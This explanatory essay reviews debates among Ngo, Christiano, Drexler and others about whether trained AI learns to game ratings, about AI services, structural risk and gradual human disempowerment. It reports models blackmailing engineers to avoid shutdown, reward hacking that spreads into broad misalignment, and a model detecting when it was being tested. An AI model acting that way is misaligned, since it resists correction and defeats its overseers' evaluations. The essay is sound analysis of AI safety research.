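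By the end, Ngo was "much more sympathetic" to the argument than when he wrote the essay. He had thought Christiano was predicting specific mistakes, such as a system trained to reduce crime learning to reduce reported crime. He found a general desire for high ratings more plausible, because many kinds of training could produce it. But he said that the argument relied heavily on Christiano's idea of a "natural" generalisation, and that nobody had properly explained this idea.

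Christiano agreed that the original post had hardly explored the idea, and thought the story was probably unrealistic in many ways. He often told pessimists that the chance of getting some good generalisation, if people really tried, was at least 25% or 50%, and he was happy to argue to optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%. These numbers are very rough, and he was not sure that he and Ngo differed much on the odds.

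### Two kinds of feedback

Even if a system learns the wrong motive, people might notice and withdraw the system. Ngo therefore distinguished two kinds of feedback. Type 1 feedback is easy enough to collect that a system can be trained on it. Type 2 feedback is harder to collect, and people use it to decide whether to deploy a system or keep it running. Many things are too hard to measure thousands of times in training but easy enough to check after a system is in use. Ngo argued that a system would not learn to game type 2 feedback, because nobody would have trained it on that feedback.

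A third commenter estimated that type 2 feedback could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per evaluation, since developers need it only once rather than at every step of training. That favours Ngo, because a much more careful evaluation might be much closer to what people really want. But developers design type 1 feedback so that their systems will do well on type 2. If the two are alike, doing well on type 2 provides little new information.

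In Christiano's simplified example, type 1 feedback is a human's rating one week after the system acts, type 2 feedback is a rating after one year, and people really care about the rating after a hundred years. A law enforcement system that could hide its failures for two years would get good ratings at one week and one year, and a terrible one at a hundred years. Christiano thought there was a significant chance of getting a system that worked for a year but not indefinitely, even though the example was much easier than reality. People can't wait a century for the last rating, and he doubted they could even clearly define what they wanted.

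Christiano also thought that training might reach type 2 feedback fairly easily. Going from one second to one month covers a little over six orders of magnitude, and going from one month to two years adds about 1.4 more. If training already worked from a second to a month, he argued, two years was not much further. He also considered 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans a realistic amount of data. Still, he put the chance that long-term results would be far too expensive to train on at close to 50%.

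The arithmetic is right, but it supports Christiano's conclusion only if the difficulty depends on the ratio between the two lengths of time. Ngo denied this when he said that longer tasks are often different tasks. By the same arithmetic, the step from one year to a hundred, two orders of magnitude, is only slightly longer than the step from one week to one year. Christiano's worry about the longer step therefore has to rest on the lack of any way to check it.

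Ngo replied that a system only had to avoid becoming misaligned enough to cause a disaster, not stay aligned forever. A system that people used for separate tasks would have to be very misaligned to carry out a systematic plan of deception. He thought that reasoning about a design, and rapid tests over days or weeks, would shape AI far more than selection over years. He also expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people, to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. Christiano answered that developers would try several strategies and keep what did well on type 2 feedback. They would also collect examples of bad behaviour from real use, and even a small amount of this data might teach a system to pass.

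### Evidence from trained models

Later experiments support parts of both positions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in AI models from several companies. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Anthropic's older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test, but not on separate audits. Training a model on the quite different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

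The result with similar dilemmas is close to what Christiano feared, since the model learned to do well on the measure without improving more widely. *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that such training quietly makes the test less informative. In the thread's terms, developers who train on type 2 feedback turn it into type 1 feedback and lose their independent check. The result with ethical advice supports Ngo, because it shows that good behaviour can carry over to situations unlike those in training.

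The blackmail itself is poor evidence that models learn to please raters. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the behaviour came from the model's initial training on text, before anyone rewarded it for its answers. The later training with human ratings covered ordinary chat but not the use of software tools, so it left the behaviour in place.

Another attempt to shape a model's behaviour carried over less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with midtraining, an extra stage between a model's initial and final training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. This counts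 against Ngo's hope that a general motive will carry over by default, but it does not show that the model's motive was a desire for high ratings.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, bears more directly on the dispute. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that when models hacked their rewards in environments developers use for real training, the behaviour generalised to "egregious misalignment". This supports Christiano's view that flawed measures can teach a model bad motives. But misbehaviour that spreads so widely is more than a wish to score well, and looks more like a step towards what the second part of his post describes. The same piece says that developers have so far met the easy version of the problem.

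There is also evidence against Ngo's claim that systems will not game evaluations they were never trained on. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but had detected when Anthropic was testing it. A model that can detect a test may behave differently during it, even without training on that particular test. The score was therefore weak evidence about whether Sonnet was misaligned in ordinary use.

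Ngo expected whole disciplines to work on evaluation, but this would help only while people could still tell good behaviour from bad. *Returning to ARC* similarly notes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect them to fail once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out, and that nobody knows when that will happen.

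## AI services, structural risk and gradual loss of control

### Drexler's AI services

Christiano and Ngo mostly argued about what goals a single trained system would develop. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI has to be a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. Some services coordinate others and some develop new ones, so the collection can do whatever an AGI could.

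Drexler gives the example of a translation service, which might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. But developers who train it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on translating text, and the service would gain nothing from making plans about the future. The collection of services can also improve quickly without any agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing and testing a network, and if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too. Drexler concludes that self-modifying AGI agents would add danger and very little value.

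Drexler did not think a world of AI services would be safe, and warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen bad actors and make products more addictive. Ngo's 2021 essay does not mention Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), and borrows from him only the word "Paretotopia", for the great prosperity that AI could bring. But misuse and addiction are among the dangers Ngo considers, and both could arise in Drexler's world even if nobody built an AGI agent.

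Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on CAIS* in January 2019. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do.

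But he doubted that services could compete with unified agents. Many complex tasks do not divide neatly into separate parts. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on much else that he knew. He could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. An AGI might well have modules, but he expected developers who specified each module's job to lose to developers who let training determine it. Humans also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to put them in one system that picks up new tasks quickly, which Ngo would call an AGI.

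Ngo expected companies to replace human decision-makers with AI because it would be more efficient. Once a chief executive couldn't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company would have no reason to keep the executive. Companies would then merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions itself, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

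In his report, however, Drexler argues that competition gives companies and governments little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Speed matters in missile defence and high-frequency trading, so AI will tend to control those actions directly. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options to leaders, who could pick one by instinct if they were in a hurry. A strategy that people approve in advance can also include very fast responses, as American nuclear plans do. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

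Ngo's executive is in that position, because shareholders can remove an executive who adds nothing. Drexler's stronger point is that giving up control adds risk for a slight gain. But this protects human influence only while people can judge the options. An executive who can't tell a good option from a bad one has little influence over the company, even if every decision still needs a human signature.

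Ngo thought, with less confidence, that safety researchers should concentrate on unbounded agents even if AI services came first. He considered services much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and argued that a larger risk is usually easier to reduce in absolute terms. In a hypothetical example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points from cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths.

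### One general model for many tasks

Drexler's report came out shortly before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2, and it does not discuss foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A 2023 post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, uses hypothetical costs to show why these models matter. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will start with the most profitable tasks and work slowly down the list. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, while a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Automation could then spread very quickly from almost no tasks to almost all of them.

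The post also predicts that only a few firms will be able to afford the best base models. Most of the important AIs would be built from one of these, so a flaw in a base model could spread throughout the economy, although having so few developers might make control easier. Some models would still be specialised, because general models cost more to run. A company might shrink a model that only translates, but would want one that runs a business to be as general as possible.

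Drexler expects people to prevent AI systems from colluding by having systems with different knowledge and roles check each other. This is harder if they are all versions of the same model. In his 2023 follow-up to *Reframing Superintelligence*, he answers that developers can make the versions differ through further training and prompts. He admits that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that general agents now seem easier to build than he had thought. He still considers his AI services model a good fit, because people adapt general models to particular jobs. He expects the main threat to come from misaligned humans, which is close to Ngo's worry about elites.

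By late 2026, the leading systems were general and agentic. Even in 2023, Drexler's follow-up listed translation, medical question answering and code writing among the services a single language model could provide. This supports Ngo's argument that one system with shared faculties would take on many jobs. It also means the decades of powerful narrow systems implied by the forecast he relied on will not happen.

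Drexler was right about how AI would improve. In the follow-up, he points out that developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models and to provide feedback during training. Humans supervised this work, and no single agent was rewriting itself. But AI feedback replaces judgements that people used to make, which fits Ngo's prediction that efficiency would reduce the human role. This matters for Drexler's model, which depends on human supervision remaining meaningful.

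### Structural risk and great power war

Ngo took the idea of structural risk from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they object to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. This division draws attention to the last step before the harm. A technology can also do harm by changing people's incentives, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

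Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would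 not have removed that pressure.

The most serious case concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state with missiles hidden on submarines can wait in a crisis, because its enemy can't destroy them all. If AI let the enemy analyse data well enough to track the submarines, along with land-based missiles and command systems, the state would have reason to fear losing its weapons if it waited. That would put it under pressure to escalate first, even if its aims were purely defensive. The fear alone can create this pressure, whether or not the enemy could find every submarine.

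This case fits the title of Ngo's essay better than most of his own examples. The AI might only analyse sensor data, and the war might involve no autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not estimate how likely this case is, and say its plausibility remains to be seen. They see a similar danger in cybersecurity. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

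Ngo gives structural risk a single paragraph. He agrees with both concerns and adds one about new weapons. Nuclear weapons are easy enough to build that rival powers can deter each other, but hard enough that most states don't have them. AI might help someone invent weapons that are much more powerful or much cheaper. The more powerful they are, the more important it is to stop them spreading. He says he has little to add to what others have written, so one of his four closing questions, about what makes great power conflict more likely, rests almost entirely on other people's arguments.

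Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that structural risks often require states to act together, because one actor's restraint may barely change the danger. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If every state reasons this way, each can end up with weapons it would have preferred nobody to have. Past agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggest that rivals can sometimes avoid this, but they need to notice the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority.

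### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It describes a scenario in which humans lose influence because the economy, culture and the state no longer depend on them. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and companies succeed in making each system do what its developers intend. The paper contrasts this scenario with one in which misaligned systems suddenly seize power, and cites a 2022 paper led by Ngo as an example of work on that danger.

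These institutions now serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because it has always existed. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and about 70% of GDP is consumer spending. The economy produces coffee for people largely because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because their work is useful.

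If AI does the work more cheaply, this connection weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't, and people have less reason to learn skills that machines will soon have. The change may begin with people who use AI well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

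Culture and the state both depend on people. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but it could outlast them if AI systems can keep spreading it. States need citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate them and listen to them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to do either.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich through investments or government payments, but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This could end in extinction. They think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

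*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic case in *Gradual Disempowerment* unconvincing as stated. It takes more seriously a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, which it calls only possibly plausible and compares to the gradual ending of Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe. A commenter in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical evidence. This is a fair complaint, since *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how each pressure could work but doesn't measure its strength.

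When Kulveit shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution and few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power to other humans, so the comparison supports this view only if AI systems would use power well or matter morally themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, some loss of control would be tolerable as long as people could still influence outcomes.

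### Whether people would stop it

Ngo's objection to the slow-rolling catastrophe relied on two default expectations: that the benefits of new technology outweigh its harms, and that people stop uses of it that are bad for humanity. Kulveit and colleagues raise both as objections to their own argument and reject them. They accept that technology has usually made people better off, but say this was because economies and states still needed people. They also think people may be unable to coordinate, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them.

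The disagreement is partly about history. Ngo thinks that oppressed groups gained better treatment mainly because of the moral concerns of people who already held power. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens. But slave owners relied completely on the labour of slaves and still did not grant them rights, so dependence matters most when people can withhold their work.

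The second expectation matters more to the dispute, because people can lose relative power while still benefiting greatly. Ngo argued that an unprecedented harm should provoke unprecedented opposition. That argument works for harms people can see, but if incomes are rising and the economy is growing, people may do very little to oppose their loss of influence until they can no longer reverse it.

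A reader of Ngo's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described another way people might fail to act. Society is already too complex for any person to understand fully. Narrow AI might simplify it at first, but people and AI systems would keep adding rules and features to manage each new invention. People would come to depend on AI systems to handle arrangements they could not follow. If civilisation then began to decline, they would be less able than they are now to work out why. This scenario requires neither a hostile agent nor a fall in human wages, but the reader offered no evidence that complexity would grow faster than the ability to manage it.

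A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a fallacy in which specialists in each part of society assume that another part, which they understand less well, will solve the problem. Ngo's essay is open to this criticism. He expects governments to punish harmful companies and the public to push the rich to share, but says less about what would keep governments responsive if they no longer needed the public.

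The strongest support for Ngo here comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as passive. Societies interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. Jedlička is not quite fair in saying that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, because they discuss voting, strikes and regulation at length and argue that AI would weaken them. But he is right that they say little about open conflict. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval, so even successful resistance might not be orderly or safe.

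Two public appeals in 2023 partly test Ngo's second expectation. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

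These appeals count against the idea that society would drift into danger without noticing, because they came before any catastrophe and some people who signed the May statement profit from AI. But the leading developers did not agree to a pause and went on to release stronger models. Any company that stopped alone risked falling behind its rivals, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

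A pause is also better suited to preventing a sudden loss of control than a gradual one. It would give developers time to make powerful systems safer, but a model that passed every safety test could still replace workers, advisers and officials. People have been quick to organise against a sudden loss of control, which they can picture. There is much less sign of a similar effort to preserve human influence in an economy where AI works as intended.
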